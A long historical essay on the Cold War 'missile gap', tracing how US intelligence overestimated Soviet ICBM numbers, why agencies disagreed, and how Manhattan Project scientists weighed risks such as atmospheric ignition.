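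The agencies had detected four launches from the new test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. Two had carried the satellites, and they were not sure whether the other two had tested a missile or a satellite launcher. They had much better evidence on shorter-range missiles. The Soviet Union had fired at least 300 of these since 1953, with few failures. From that record the agencies judged that the ICBM would need 20 to 50 test flights, and that the Soviet Union could probably work up to three or four a month. At those rates the tests would take between 5 and 17 months, which fits the forecast dates.

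The flights came far more slowly. By August 1958, a year after the first, the agencies had counted between four and six. According to the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957), a briefing from the same week as the December estimate, the agencies had previously expected the first ICBMs in 1960 or 1961. That forecast was more accurate than the one that replaced it.

The agencies reached the larger figures in the December estimate by imagining a programme of 500 ICBMs at 50 launching sites and asking whether the Soviet economy could support it. They assumed that output would rise from 6 or 7 missiles a month to about 40 within 10 to 14 months, and that the factories might have to make more than 700 missiles to deliver 500 to the sites. They costed several versions, including one with 50 trains of more than 100 wagons each, at between $2.2 billion and $3.5 billion. They concluded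 that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs about a year after the first ten, and 500 after two or at most three years.

This was a study of capability, as the agencies stated. They wrote that they had chosen the figures arbitrarily, had no evidence that the Soviet Union was planning such a programme, and did not know which factories were making ICBMs. But they also wrote on the first page that the Soviet Union would seek a "substantial" ICBM force as rapidly as possible, and a footnote defined "substantial" as 500 missiles. A reader who saw both the statement and the footnote would reasonably have taken 500 as a forecast.

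In August 1958 the agencies moved the dates back a little. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* projected the first ten prototypes in 1959 and said the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and 500 in 1961, or 1962 at the latest. Footnotes to the two larger figures explained that they measured capacity, not how many missiles the Soviet Union would want or stockpile, but did little to prevent confusion between the two. Ten years later Stoertz reviewed the episode for the agency in a paper now included in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). He listed the December 1957 estimate of 500 missiles as the greatest overestimate of the period.

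### From capacity to intention

The slow pace of Soviet testing eventually changed how the estimates were made. In November 1958, when the Soviet Union had carried out ten ICBM tests, an advisory panel led by Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft expected 20 to 30 more by the following July. When the panel met again in August 1959, there had been only 15. It concluded that the programme was "deliberate", not the crash effort the agencies had suspected in 1957.

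In the February 1960 estimate, the agencies therefore tried to forecast what the Soviet Union would build, instead of describing what it could build as they had before. They also began to count missiles on launchers, the pads and equipment used to fire them, because a missile without a launcher is no immediate threat.

The analysts calculated that the Soviet Union would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 to be very confident of severely damaging American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. Only a crash programme could produce so many in time, and they saw no sign of one. They inferred that Soviet leaders wanted a smaller force, big enough to deter an attack or to strike first if one seemed imminent, and estimated that it would have 140 to 200 missiles on launchers at that date. According to an in-house CIA history that Bird and Bird reprint, 140 matched the output of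 one factory and 200 the output of two.

The new method lowered the forecast, but it still used no information from anyone who knew the Soviet plan. The agencies had replaced an arbitrary number with a guess about what a sensible Soviet planner would want, based on American calculations of how many missiles each target required.

By August 1960 the US intelligence agencies could no longer agree on a single forecast of Soviet missile numbers. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) records that the agency had expected 150 missiles on launchers in mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected 50 and the Air Force 200.

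The table compares the main estimates with the number of launchers the CIA later calculated from its study of the whole Soviet programme. The 1957 and 1958 forecasts are for missiles and the later ones are for launchers, so the comparison in the first two rows is approximate. The row for August 1960 gives the CIA's own forecast.

| Date of estimate | Forecast | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959; capacity for 100 about a year later, and for 500 two or at most three years after the first ten | 4 in mid-1960; 4 in mid-1961; 38 in mid-1962 |
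| August 1958 | 10 missiles in 1959; capacity for 100 in 1960, and for 500 in 1961 or at the latest 1962 | 4 in mid-1960; 4 in mid-1961; 38 in mid-1962 |
| February 1960 | 35 in mid-1960; 140–200 in mid-1961; 250–350 in mid-1962; 350–450 in mid-1963 | 4; 4; 38; 91 |
| August 1960 | 150 in mid-1961; 400 in mid-1963 | 4; 91 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 in mid-1961; 100–200 in mid-1962; 150–300 in mid-1963 | 4; 38; 91 |
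| September 1961 | 10–25 at that date; 75–125 in mid-1963 | 4 in mid-1961; 91 in mid-1963 |

The February 1960 forecast was 35 to 50 times too high for mid-1961, but only four to five times too high for mid-1963. The Soviet Union did build a sizeable missile force, though later than the agencies expected and with a different missile.

### A good missile that few crews could use

The agencies called the missile they had watched at Tyuratam the SS-6. About 80 per cent of the SS-6s launched between mid-1957 and mid-1960 flew successfully, and the agencies took this as a reason to expect many of them.

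But the SS-6 was a very awkward weapon. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) described a missile about twice as bulky as the American Atlas. It probably had to travel by rail, and its liquid propellants could not be stored in its tanks, so each launching site needed storage for at least five large rail tank cars of propellant per missile. Soviet leaders seem to have decided in about 1958 to field only a few and wait for a smaller successor, but the intelligence agencies did not work this out until 1961.

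The Soviet decision explains why good evidence about the tests led to a poor forecast. American radar and other sensors revealed much about how far the missile flew, how much it carried and how often it failed, but not how many the Soviet Union had ordered. Continued testing even supported the wrong conclusion, because analysts expected a country to deploy a missile it kept testing.

The successor missile exploded at Tyuratam in October 1960 during its first launch attempt, killing or injuring hundreds of people. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, was among the dead. Moscow Radio reported that he had died in a plane crash. Over the following months, American analysts worked out what had happened.

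### Searching for launching sites

To test their forecasts directly, the agencies had to find the launch sites or show that there were none. U-2 aircraft photographed Tyuratam in August 1957 and took clear pictures of the two main test centres, but they could not cover the whole Soviet Union. President Eisenhower also stopped the flights for sixteen months, partly because of Soviet protests. As long as some territory remained unseen, Day writes in *Of myths and missiles*, Air Force analysts could insist that large numbers of missiles were there.

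In early 1960 a group drawn from several agencies examined every suspected ICBM site. According to a recollection released by the Department of Defense, the group's April report named the test range at Tyuratam as the only operational site. Two months earlier, the agencies had forecast 35 missiles on launchers by the middle of the year. The in-house CIA history records that the group considered about 95 places and classed one as confirmed, none as probable, four as possible and twelve as undecided. The rest were doubtful or could be ruled out.

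Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, used American experience to estimate that a programme of 500 missiles might need numerous factories and as many as 500,000 construction workers. Secrecy and gaps in the photographs could explain why analysts had not seen a launching pad, but could not easily explain why they had not seen signs of activity on this scale.

The agencies still held that the Soviets might have deployed missiles without leaving firm evidence. This view had some merit, because the agencies reckoned that they often learned the scale of a Soviet construction programme only one or two years after it began, so they might well have missed sites under construction in 1959. Sherman Kent, who ran the estimates office, wrote in a briefing note of February 1961 that the evidence on production and deployment was so fragmentary that the office would have preferred to give no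 numbers at all. It gave them because the ICBM was the one threat for which the United States had no answer.

On 1 May 1960 Soviet air defences shot down Francis Gary Powers's U-2, which ended U-2 flights over the Soviet Union. Powers had been on his way to photograph suspected missile sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya, in the north. Both places did have missile sites, so a successful flight might have settled much of the argument about the missile gap a year earlier.

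### Satellites and a spy

Corona, the first American reconnaissance satellite, replaced the U-2 flights over the Soviet Union. It dropped its film back to earth in a capsule. A test flight succeeded on 10 August 1960, and the next satellite, launched a week later with a camera, returned the first usable satellite pictures of the Soviet Union. That mission photographed more of the country than all 24 U-2 flights together, though in much less detail. The next successful mission, in December, photographed Plesetsk.

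Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, provided information about Soviet decisions, which the analysts had lacked. He first met American and British officers in April 1961. In a report dated 16 May, he called the missile gap a hoax and said the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted the West to believe in a huge ICBM force that hardly existed. He added that the Soviet Union would have many missiles in time, because the whole economy was working towards it.

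A single source, however well placed, did not settle the question. In the CIA estimate of June 1961, the agencies put a very similar report from an unnamed source in a footnote and still forecast 50 to 100 launchers for that month in the main text. They had not confirmed any site outside the test range, but they thought two to four sites were probably in operation, most likely with four or six launchers each, for a total of 8 to 24. They based the rest of the forecast on their sense of the programme's pace and an allowance for what they had probably missed.

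During the summer, better Corona photographs showed two ICBM complexes that closely resembled installations at the test range. Analysts now knew what to look for, so they rechecked the suspected sites and lowered the estimate after finding that many had no missiles.

On 21 September 1961 the agencies issued a new estimate, the CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. They put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers able to fire at the United States, and expected little growth for some months. They also reported good intelligence coverage of more than 50 per cent of the areas where ICBM deployment was most likely.

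Seeing half the area was enough to justify so large a reduction, because a big force would have been hard to miss. The June forecast implied 10 to 15 operational complexes. Suppose there were ten, each equally likely to lie in the seen or the unseen half. The chance that no more than one would lie in the seen half is 11 in 1,024, or about 1 per cent. With only two complexes, the chance would be 75 per cent. Partial coverage could therefore rule out a large force while leaving the exact size of a small one uncertain. The real odds were less clear-cut, because Soviet planners did not choose sites at random and analysts could overlook a site in a blurred photograph.

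### Why 25 and four are both in the record

The September ceiling of 25 launchers was an upper estimate, while Ellsberg's figure of four ICBMs is what later analysts found to have existed. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (October 1963) concluded that the Soviet Union had deployed the SS-6 on only four launchers, all at Plesetsk, which the agencies did not firmly identify as an SS-6 site until 1962.

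The agencies gave a range of 10 to 25 for what might have existed, based on what they could see in September 1961. For the low end, they assumed that the Soviet Union could fire a few missiles from Tyuratam and from one other complex, perhaps Plesetsk. For the high end, they allowed for a few more complexes that were already operating but that nobody had found.

Part of the difference therefore comes from what each figure includes. Tyuratam had at least four pads by then. Adding them to the four launchers at Plesetsk gives eight, close to the low end of the range, although two of the Tyuratam pads were probably meant for the newer missile. The rest of the difference was error. Even the low end was too high, and Stoertz's review acknowledges that the agencies later reduced the figure again. The error was much smaller than the one in June, and a reader could see where the upper figure came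 from.

The same estimate also forecast the growth of the Soviet force well. The agencies now based their figures on complexes that they had found or thought likely, each with eight launchers. For the low case, they assumed that six complexes were under construction and that two more would begin by the end of the year. Those eight complexes would have 64 launchers, and the 10 launchers that might already exist brought the total to about 75. For the high case, they assumed twelve complexes and 25 existing launchers, or about 125 in total. In mid-1963 the Soviet Union had 91.

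US intelligence analysts had been less accurate about medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not the United States. In February 1960 they expected the Soviet Union to have 250 launchers for these missiles in mid-1961 and then stop adding more. In September 1961 they believed it already had 250 to 300 and expected it to have 350 to 450 within two years. They acknowledged that Soviet planners apparently wanted more of these missiles than the analysts had supposed. Most of the launchers were in the western Soviet Union, within range of NATO countries in Europe.

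## Why the same evidence gave different numbers

Missing data made errors possible, but it doesn't explain why nearly all the American errors about Soviet bombers and ICBMs were overestimates, or why agencies that shared their evidence disagreed so widely. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is with British analysts, who worked from very similar, perhaps identical, raw intelligence.

### What British analysts assumed

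In 1956 the British expected the Soviet Union to have 200 long-range bombers by the middle of 1957 and 400 a year later. The Americans expected 350 and then 600. Most American agencies also believed that the first few Soviet ICBMs were ready for use on 1 January 1960. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which approved the country's main estimates, judged in 1960 that the missile would enter service in 1961 or 1962, though test crews might be able to fire a few development models before then. Overall, the British were more accurate about the ICBM programme.

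The US Air Force and the British committee started from different assumptions about what Soviet leaders wanted. According to Kaplan's chapter in Bird and Bird, an Air Force panel reported in September 1957 that the first Soviet objective was to destroy or neutralise American nuclear forces. The panel thought the Soviet Union might be able to do this by 1963, with three missiles aimed at each bomber base and missile site. An analyst who believes that will expect Soviet factories to build missiles as fast as they can. The British committee thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to start a world war deliberately, and worried more about miscalculation. It also assumed that the ICBM had to compete for resources, and in 1959 it believed that space launches were slowing the missile's development. When the Soviet press reported missiles with a range of 8,000 nautical miles, the committee said its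 own evidence did not support this.

The British may also have been right partly for bad reasons. The historian Aldrich quotes British reports from about 1945 that dismissed the Russians in openly racist terms, and compares them with Britain's disastrous underestimate of Japan in the 1930s. Contempt for a rival lowers estimates whether or not the rival is weak. The Royal Air Force's self-interest could also have lowered them. In 1960 Field Marshal Sir Gerald Templer, who was reviewing British military intelligence, wrote that no air force could dispassionately judge a weapon that threatened its reason for existing. He was suggesting that the Royal Air Force would play down Soviet missiles to protect its bombers. The Air Ministry rejected this and said discussion in the joint committee would expose any bias.

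British analysts did poorly at estimating the number of Soviet medium-range missiles, the ones that could reach Britain. In 1959 they had no reliable evidence of an operational site for any surface-to-surface missile. But an agent had photographed long trailers on a military train in East Germany, and the analysts calculated that the liquid oxygen there could fuel 100 missiles of one type. They concluded that the Soviet Union might have 700 or 800 of that type. In 1962, with better evidence, they put the whole medium- and intermediate-range force at 280 to 310. The second figure seems to count launchers, which can fire more than once, so the two are not strictly comparable. Still, in 1959 the British inferred a large total from a few observed objects, much as the Americans did with ICBMs. The British method was not generally better, because its assumptions happened to suit the small ICBM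 programme and worked less well elsewhere.

### Four positions in one estimate

Similar differences appeared within the American government. The NIE of June 1961 contains an agreed text and three dissents. The table shows each forecast of Soviet ICBM launchers alongside the numbers the CIA later calculated.

| Position | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
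| State Department | 75–125 | 150–300 | 200–450 |
| Army and Navy | "a few" | 50–100 | 100–200 |
| Air Force | at least 120 | 300 | 550 |
| Actual launchers | 4 | 38 | 91 |

The Army and Navy treated the failure to find launching sites as evidence that there were hardly any. They argued in the CIA text of the estimate that launchers for such an unwieldy missile would take major construction work, and that American intelligence would have noticed any substantial programme. They added that in earlier programmes the Soviet Union had built a trial launching site at the test range before the operational ones, or at the same time. No such site for the ICBM had appeared until 1960.

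The Air Force thought that the other agencies' low figures showed only how well Soviet secrecy worked. It named six areas where it considered the evidence of missiles reasonably good, and believed they held 10 to 15 launching complexes. It was studying about 20 more areas. It wrote that if some of the suspected areas turned out to be mistakes, others would "undoubtedly" replace them, so by this reasoning it could rule out every individual site without lowering its total.

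Roger Hilsman, the State Department's director of intelligence, wanted two figures, one for the probable Soviet force and one for the largest possible. He put the largest at 200 launchers. He reasoned that a site took 18 to 24 months to build, that the Soviet Union was very unlikely to have started building before its first missile test in 1957, and that a faster pace would have caused severe organisational problems. He said a force of 200 was definitely less likely than one of 100, but he thought policymakers needed to know what they could not rule out.

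The Army and the Air Force disagreed mainly about how likely American searches were to miss a large Soviet programme, though neither wrote down an estimate. Suppose two analysts start out thinking a large programme and a tiny one equally likely, and then learn that the search has found nothing, as it always would if the programme were tiny. The first analyst thinks the search would miss a large programme one time in ten, so its probability falls to about 9 per cent. The second thinks the search would miss it nine times in ten, so its probability is still 47 per cent. The two services could have settled the matter by testing how well the searches worked, for example by checking how soon they had found other Soviet construction projects. The agencies had already found a delay of one to two years in detection, which gave the Air Force some support in 1960 but less with each month that passed.

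### Interest or belief

The armed services' forecasts also suited their budgets, as Kaplan argues in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the record of a panel discussion. The Air Force ran the American bombers and ICBMs, so a large Soviet force strengthened its case for more of both. The Army had no long-range nuclear weapons to buy. The Navy was about to acquire Polaris, a missile launched from submarines, but many naval officers had turned against nuclear weapons after the Navy's large new aircraft carrier lost out to the Air Force's B-36 bomber. Another panellist, the historian John Prados, added that the CIA had an interest too, because it was trying to establish its own expertise in military analysis, which official directives had left mostly to the armed services.

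When Prados asked Stoertz, the CIA estimator, why the Army and Navy figures were lower, Stoertz thought the two older services simply had a more mature outlook. Kaplan called this "kind of nonsense". The low forecasts came closest to the truth but, as Kaplan pointed out, officials had not taken them very seriously because they assumed that the Army and Navy had ulterior motives.

Budgets don't explain the whole pattern. The State Department had no missiles to buy, yet its forecast was higher than the main text. The Army and Navy also changed their minds while their interests stayed the same. In February 1960 they expected about 140 Soviet missiles on launchers in mid-1961, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, a published text of that month's forecast. By August they expected about 50, and by the following June only "a few". The Air Force's forecast for the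 same date went from 185 to about 200 and then to at least 120. All three services responded to the failed searches to some extent, but the Air Force did so much less.

Rivalry over budgets also cannot explain why every agency's forecast was too high. Even the Army and Navy's forecast of August 1960 was more than twelve times the true number. Kaplan attributes this to an almost universal belief in American intelligence that the Soviet Union was building a force to strike first. He says CIA analysts who could find very few missiles hesitated to forecast so few. A dozen missiles could not disarm the United States, so accepting that figure would have meant reconsidering what Soviet leaders were trying to do.

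Other evidence suggests that the high estimates were sincere. Gene Poteat, a former CIA officer who had tested American missiles for Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1950s, recalled that people in the industry really believed the Soviet Union was ahead, though they worked under Air Force contracts and heard the Air Force's view. In a conversation that President Kennedy secretly recorded, Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, blamed the missile gap myth on "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic individuals in the Pentagon".

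Self-interest probably explains how the services' forecasts ranked from highest to lowest better than it explains why they were all too high. Self-interest and sincere belief are hard to separate in any one officer, since someone who has spent a career with bombers is likely to believe that bombers and missiles decide wars.

### Khrushchev's bluff

Soviet leaders encouraged the overestimate. In February 1959 Khrushchev announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. That June, according to the in-house CIA history in Bird and Bird, the agency's analysts accepted as fact that mass production had begun.

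At the JFK Library discussion, the historian Timothy Naftali used Soviet records that later became available to explain Khrushchev's boasting. Late in 1959, after visiting the United States, Khrushchev decided that the Soviet Union was spending too much on its armed forces and too little on consumers. He chose to cut conventional forces and put the money for strategic weapons into missiles that would take years to develop. He feared that the United States would take advantage of Soviet weakness in the meantime, so he behaved as though he were ahead and put pressure on the West over Berlin. American officials expected a weak rival to be cautious, so they took his confidence as a sign of strength.

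Prados says that William Whalen, an American army officer who worked for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was spying for the Soviet Union and had access to the National Intelligence Estimates. If so, Khrushchev could find out what American intelligence believed about his missiles even though American voters could not.

Khrushchev's bluff worsened the Soviet position by encouraging the United States to build more missiles. In October 1961 the American deputy secretary of defense publicly announced that the United States was ahead. Naftali thinks that Khrushchev responded by putting pressure on the Americans around the world, and that this led to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Naftali notes that Kennedy could have told Khrushchev the same thing through their private channel, but that nobody in the administration seems to have suggested it.

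### The year of maximum danger

The Gaither Report, which a government-appointed committee completed in November 1957, based a forecast about war on a forecast about missiles. American nuclear forces then consisted mainly of bombers at unprotected bases. The committee feared that the Soviet Union would soon have enough missiles to destroy most of the bombers in a surprise attack, leaving too few to retaliate. Soviet leaders might then attack, or use the threat of attack as blackmail. The committee identified a year of maximum danger, which Kaplan recalls as 1961. After that, the United States would have its own missiles in sites built to withstand a nearby nuclear explosion.

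The committee was right that the bases were vulnerable. In June 1961 the intelligence agencies calculated that about 100 Soviet launchers would give a moderate assurance of severely damaging the bomber bases, and that about 200 would do the same for both the bases and the less protected missile sites. The Soviet Union would need several thousand to threaten all the hardened sites that the United States planned. But the calculations for the bases assumed almost perfect Soviet surprise and timing, in what the CIA text calls the first ICBM salvo in history. American bombers could also disperse, and some were already in the air on alert.

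When a danger is expected by a certain date, there is little time to check the evidence. If the worst year was going to be 1961, a government that waited until 1960 for better photographs would have had no time to prepare. The date depended on the forecast of several hundred Soviet missiles, so anyone who doubted the forecast should have doubted the date too.

### The campaign of 1960

American politicians compared the Soviet forecasts with American plans, and the result was alarming. According to Kaplan, the Soviet Union was forecast to have 500 ICBMs, while the United States was due to have only 24 Atlas missiles by 1960 and 65 by 1961. The politicians were comparing the most that Soviet factories could produce with what the American government had scheduled. The gap would have looked much smaller if analysts had also calculated what American factories could produce in a crash programme.

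John F. Kennedy used the missile gap in his 1958 Senate re-election campaign and his 1960 presidential campaign. It fitted his wider charge that the country had stagnated under Eisenhower, who had been ill and had presided over a recession. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) lists the very close presidential election among the things that the supposed gap influenced. Its effect on the vote is hard to measure separately, because voters heard about it together with Kennedy's other complaints.

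The intelligence agencies looked dishonest when they switched from estimating how many missiles the Soviet Union could build to estimating how many it intended to build. In January 1960 Thomas Gates, the new secretary of defense, cited the change when he told Congress that there was no missile gap. His predecessor had said a year earlier that the Soviet Union might soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. A week after Gates spoke, Senator Lyndon Johnson, who was chairing a Senate hearing, asked Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, why the government had changed its yardstick. Dulles replied that new evidence had given analysts a better grasp of Soviet decisions. He was right that it was better to estimate intentions, but the evidence on them was thin. A senator also had reason to be suspicious when a change of definition reduced the estimated threat at the start of an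 election year.

### What the critics could not see

Eisenhower could not show his critics the U-2 photographs that gave reasons to doubt the missile gap. According to the JFK Library panel, nobody in Congress knew about the flights, not even the chairmen of the committees that oversaw the armed forces. Meanwhile the Air Force leaked its own high estimates to Joseph Alsop and other journalists, so the public learned of the most alarming forecasts. Senators who had seen these estimates could not understand how the president could deny the gap, and he could not explain without revealing the flights.

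Publishing the photographs in early 1960 would not have ended the argument, since the Air Force had access to the secret evidence and still disagreed. It would at least have shown how little anyone knew. But it would also have revealed to the Soviet Union what the cameras could photograph and created a diplomatic crisis, as the loss of Powers's aircraft did that May.

Secrecy also slowed correction inside the government. Early in 1960 the Air Force briefed the heads of the other agencies from its long list of suspected missile sites, but did not give the supporting data to the committee of specialists who could check it. The committee's chairman, an Air Force colonel, had to make a formal request to his own service before the specialists could examine the sites.

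Leaks could also spread good news. Four days after the September 1961 estimate, Alsop told his readers that the estimated maximum number of Soviet ICBMs had fallen from about 200 to well under 50.

In his 1968 review for the CIA, Stoertz concluded that the estimates of 1957 to 1960 had contributed to the crisis "but they did not cause it". He blamed the burst of Soviet missile tests and space flights that began in 1957, and the public comparison of Soviet capabilities with American plans. He pointed out that intelligence officers had neither made that comparison nor published their figures.

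An agency has an obvious interest in such a verdict, though Stoertz also admitted that the estimates were grossly too high. He is probably right that Sputnik would have caused alarm without any estimate. But calculating a gap required a figure for Soviet missiles, which the NIEs supplied. He acknowledged that people on both sides of the argument quoted the NIEs' conclusions.

### Threat inflation and misperception

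Political scientists use the term "threat inflation" when officials or interest groups present a danger as greater than a disinterested reading of the evidence would support. In many accounts, the government inflates the threat, because it controls secret information that the public cannot check. The missile gap fits these accounts only partly, because the president doubted the threat while one of his own armed services and the opposition party promoted it. Secrecy still kept the error from being corrected, in this case by preventing the government from answering its critics.

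Jervis's explanation does not require anyone to have exaggerated deliberately. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), he argues that people fit new information into their existing beliefs. This is often reasonable, since ambiguous facts mean little without a theory to interpret them, but it makes people slow to notice that the theory is wrong. The missile estimates are an example. Stoertz writes that after 1957 the estimators meant to adjust their dates gradually. Prados says that after Soviet ICBM tests stopped for more than six months, the estimators forecast just as large a threat in their next estimate.

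The two explanations suggest different remedies. If a service exaggerates to win money, someone with no financial stake should make the estimate. If analysts share a mistaken belief about the rival, removing the financial stake won't help, as the State Department's dissent shows. The analysts need someone who starts from a different belief, and British analysts could have done this for the Americans on ICBMs.

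### A high estimate as insurance

Hilsman's request for a maximum figure was a careful form of the argument that worst-case estimates serve as insurance. Kennedy made a similar argument when he said that, in an age of uncertainty, he wanted the country to err on the side of security. A president who wrongly guessed that Khrushchev was bluffing might have lost the means to retaliate.

The argument is sound as far as it concerns preparation. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the Soviet Union has enough missiles to destroy the American bombers on the ground, and that losing them would do 100 units of harm. The expected harm is 10 units. If dispersing the bombers costs 5 units and removes the danger, the government should disperse them, even though it is 90 per cent sure that the Soviet Union doesn't have enough missiles.

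But the calculation works only if analysts report the probability honestly. If they report a 90 percent chance to be safe, the expected loss becomes 90, and the government will accept a measure that costs 80, though at the true odds it should pay no more than 10. It will also count the same caution twice, in the probability and in the weight it gives to disaster.

Hilsman avoided this by labelling his two figures as possible and probable. But the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* points out that people can stress the highest number in a range for political reasons. Its example is a 1999 National Intelligence Estimate on foreign missiles, which included both "most likely" and "could" projections but put the worst case first.

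## What crash programmes risked and why they continued

The American precautions against a German bomb and a Soviet missile force were very expensive and created new dangers. The work continued even after officials learned that each rival was far behind.

### Building before anyone knew what would work

According to *Are you really in a race?*, spending on the $2 billion Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4 per cent of American GDP, equivalent to about $84 billion in 2022. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists gives the peak year as 1944 and notes that the money could have paid for other war production.

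Speed added to the cost of the Manhattan Project. In 1942 nobody knew which method would produce enough material for a bomb, so the project paid for several at once. At Oak Ridge it built one plant that separated uranium isotopes with magnets and another that did so by pumping uranium gas through porous barriers. At Hanford it built reactors to make plutonium. Work on the gas plant began before anyone had made a satisfactory barrier. The first Hanford reactor lost power within about a day of starting up in September 1944, because fission was producing xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons. The engineers restarted it by adding uranium, which they could do only because they had built more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for.

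Suppose each of three methods has an even chance of working and takes three years to try. Building all three plants at once gives a seven-in-eight chance of success within three years. Trying the methods in turn and stopping at the first success costs as much as 1.75 plants on average, but success might take nine years. A government that thinks its enemy is a year ahead will pay for the extra plants.

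The work also endangered the people who did it. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, belonged to the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, writes that Rotblat survived an accident there that gave him an estimated radiation dose of 1.5 joules per kilogram to the head and upper body. Brown does not say that haste caused the accident.

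### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

The worst danger the scientists considered was that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility in 1942. At high enough temperatures, the nuclei of light atoms can fuse and release energy. If a bomb made nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, the heat might start the same reaction in the surrounding air, and the reaction might spread around the world.

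Fusion heats the air, but fast-moving electrons in hot air give off radiation. Air is so transparent that most of this radiation escapes without warming anything nearby. If hot air always loses energy faster than fusion supplies it, the reaction dies out instead of spreading.

Teller and Emil Konopinski apparently wrote a still-unpublished report on the question in 1943. The version now available, written with Cloyd Marvin, dates from August 1946, a year after the first test, so it may not match the earlier reasoning exactly. Where the three physicists lacked measurements, they assumed the most dangerous case, for example that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they collided with enough energy. They still found that the air would lose energy faster than the reactions released it at every temperature. The margin narrowed in extremely hot air, but heating enough air to that point would have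 taken the complete fission of about 1,500 tonnes of bomb material, and the first bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

That bomb exploded in the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Some doubt about ignition remained, although Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that physicists already knew it was impossible and that Enrico Fermi was joking when he took bets on whether the test would destroy all life. James Conant, a senior science administrator who watched the test, was so stunned by the length of the flash that he thought for a moment the atmosphere had caught fire. Three months later Teller told Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the scientists had been extrapolating further from known facts. Teller was arguing for the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to make Trinity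 look riskier. The 1946 report ends with a call for more work, because its argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

The remaining risk was that the physicists had made a mistake or overlooked some process, and their calculation could not show how likely that was. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory supported their result, concluding that no bomb could set off a spreading reaction in the earth's air or oceans.

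Arthur Compton had warned that German bombs might fall in 1943, but the novelist Pearl Buck later reported that he told Oppenheimer work should stop if there was even a slight chance of igniting the atmosphere. According to Buck, Compton said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to take that chance. Anyone building the first bomb would have faced the same question, whatever they believed about Germany. But if the scientists had been less afraid of a German lead, they might have had time to make the missing measurements before the test.

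### Bombers and missiles in the 1950s

It is harder to say how much of the American build-up in the 1950s came from overestimates. Belfield writes that the United States expanded its fleet to more than 2,500 bombers in response to the inflated estimates of 1954 to 1957. The dates only partly support this. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, written in September 1961, lists 1,720 American bombers in the middle of that year, including 1,125 B-47s. The B-47 had entered service in 1951, four years before the air show that started the bomber scare. The scare could have influenced how many bombers the Air Force later bought, but not the decision to build a large jet bomber force.

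The response to Sputnik was broader. Bird and Bird write that the Soviet missile and satellite launches of 1957 led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once, and to introduce new science courses and financial aid for students. Sputnik would have caused alarm even without any intelligence estimate, so the missile gap can explain only part of this response.

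Keeping these weapons ready to fire was dangerous. On 24 January 1961 a B-52 on airborne alert broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, killing three of its crew and dropping two hydrogen bombs. Neither exploded, but one of them went through most of the steps towards detonation. In 1963 and 1964 three Atlas missiles blew up in their silos near Roswell, New Mexico, while crews were practising loading them with propellant. McNamara had planned to increase the number of weapons on alert from 1,390 in mid-1961 to 2,350 a year later.

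The Air Force kept bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. The overestimate of Soviet missiles contributed to this alert by making such an attack look much more likely than it was. That does not show that the overestimate caused the Goldsboro crash, because the Soviet Union also had bombers, and the Air Force might have continued the alert even with an accurate missile estimate.

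### Why Rotblat left and his colleagues stayed

Rotblat had joined the Manhattan Project because he thought an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using a German one. In late 1944, when the Alsos mission found that Germany had no bomb, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Rotblat had begun to doubt the German threat soon after he arrived at Los Alamos. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls thinking that if the work was taking the Americans so long, his fear that Germany would be first was groundless. Compton and Harold Urey had also judged Germany's speed from the American project, but in 1942 its progress led them to predict that Germany would be quick. In a 1998 interview, Rotblat added that he had stayed for a time because he could not be sure that the Germans hadn't found a short cut.

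Rotblat also describes a dinner in March 1944 at which General Groves said the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. The remark shocked Rotblat, but he worked on the bomb for another eight months, so the news about Germany was probably the bigger reason he left.

Rotblat's account gives several reasons why other scientists stayed. The most common was curiosity: they wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and thought any debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

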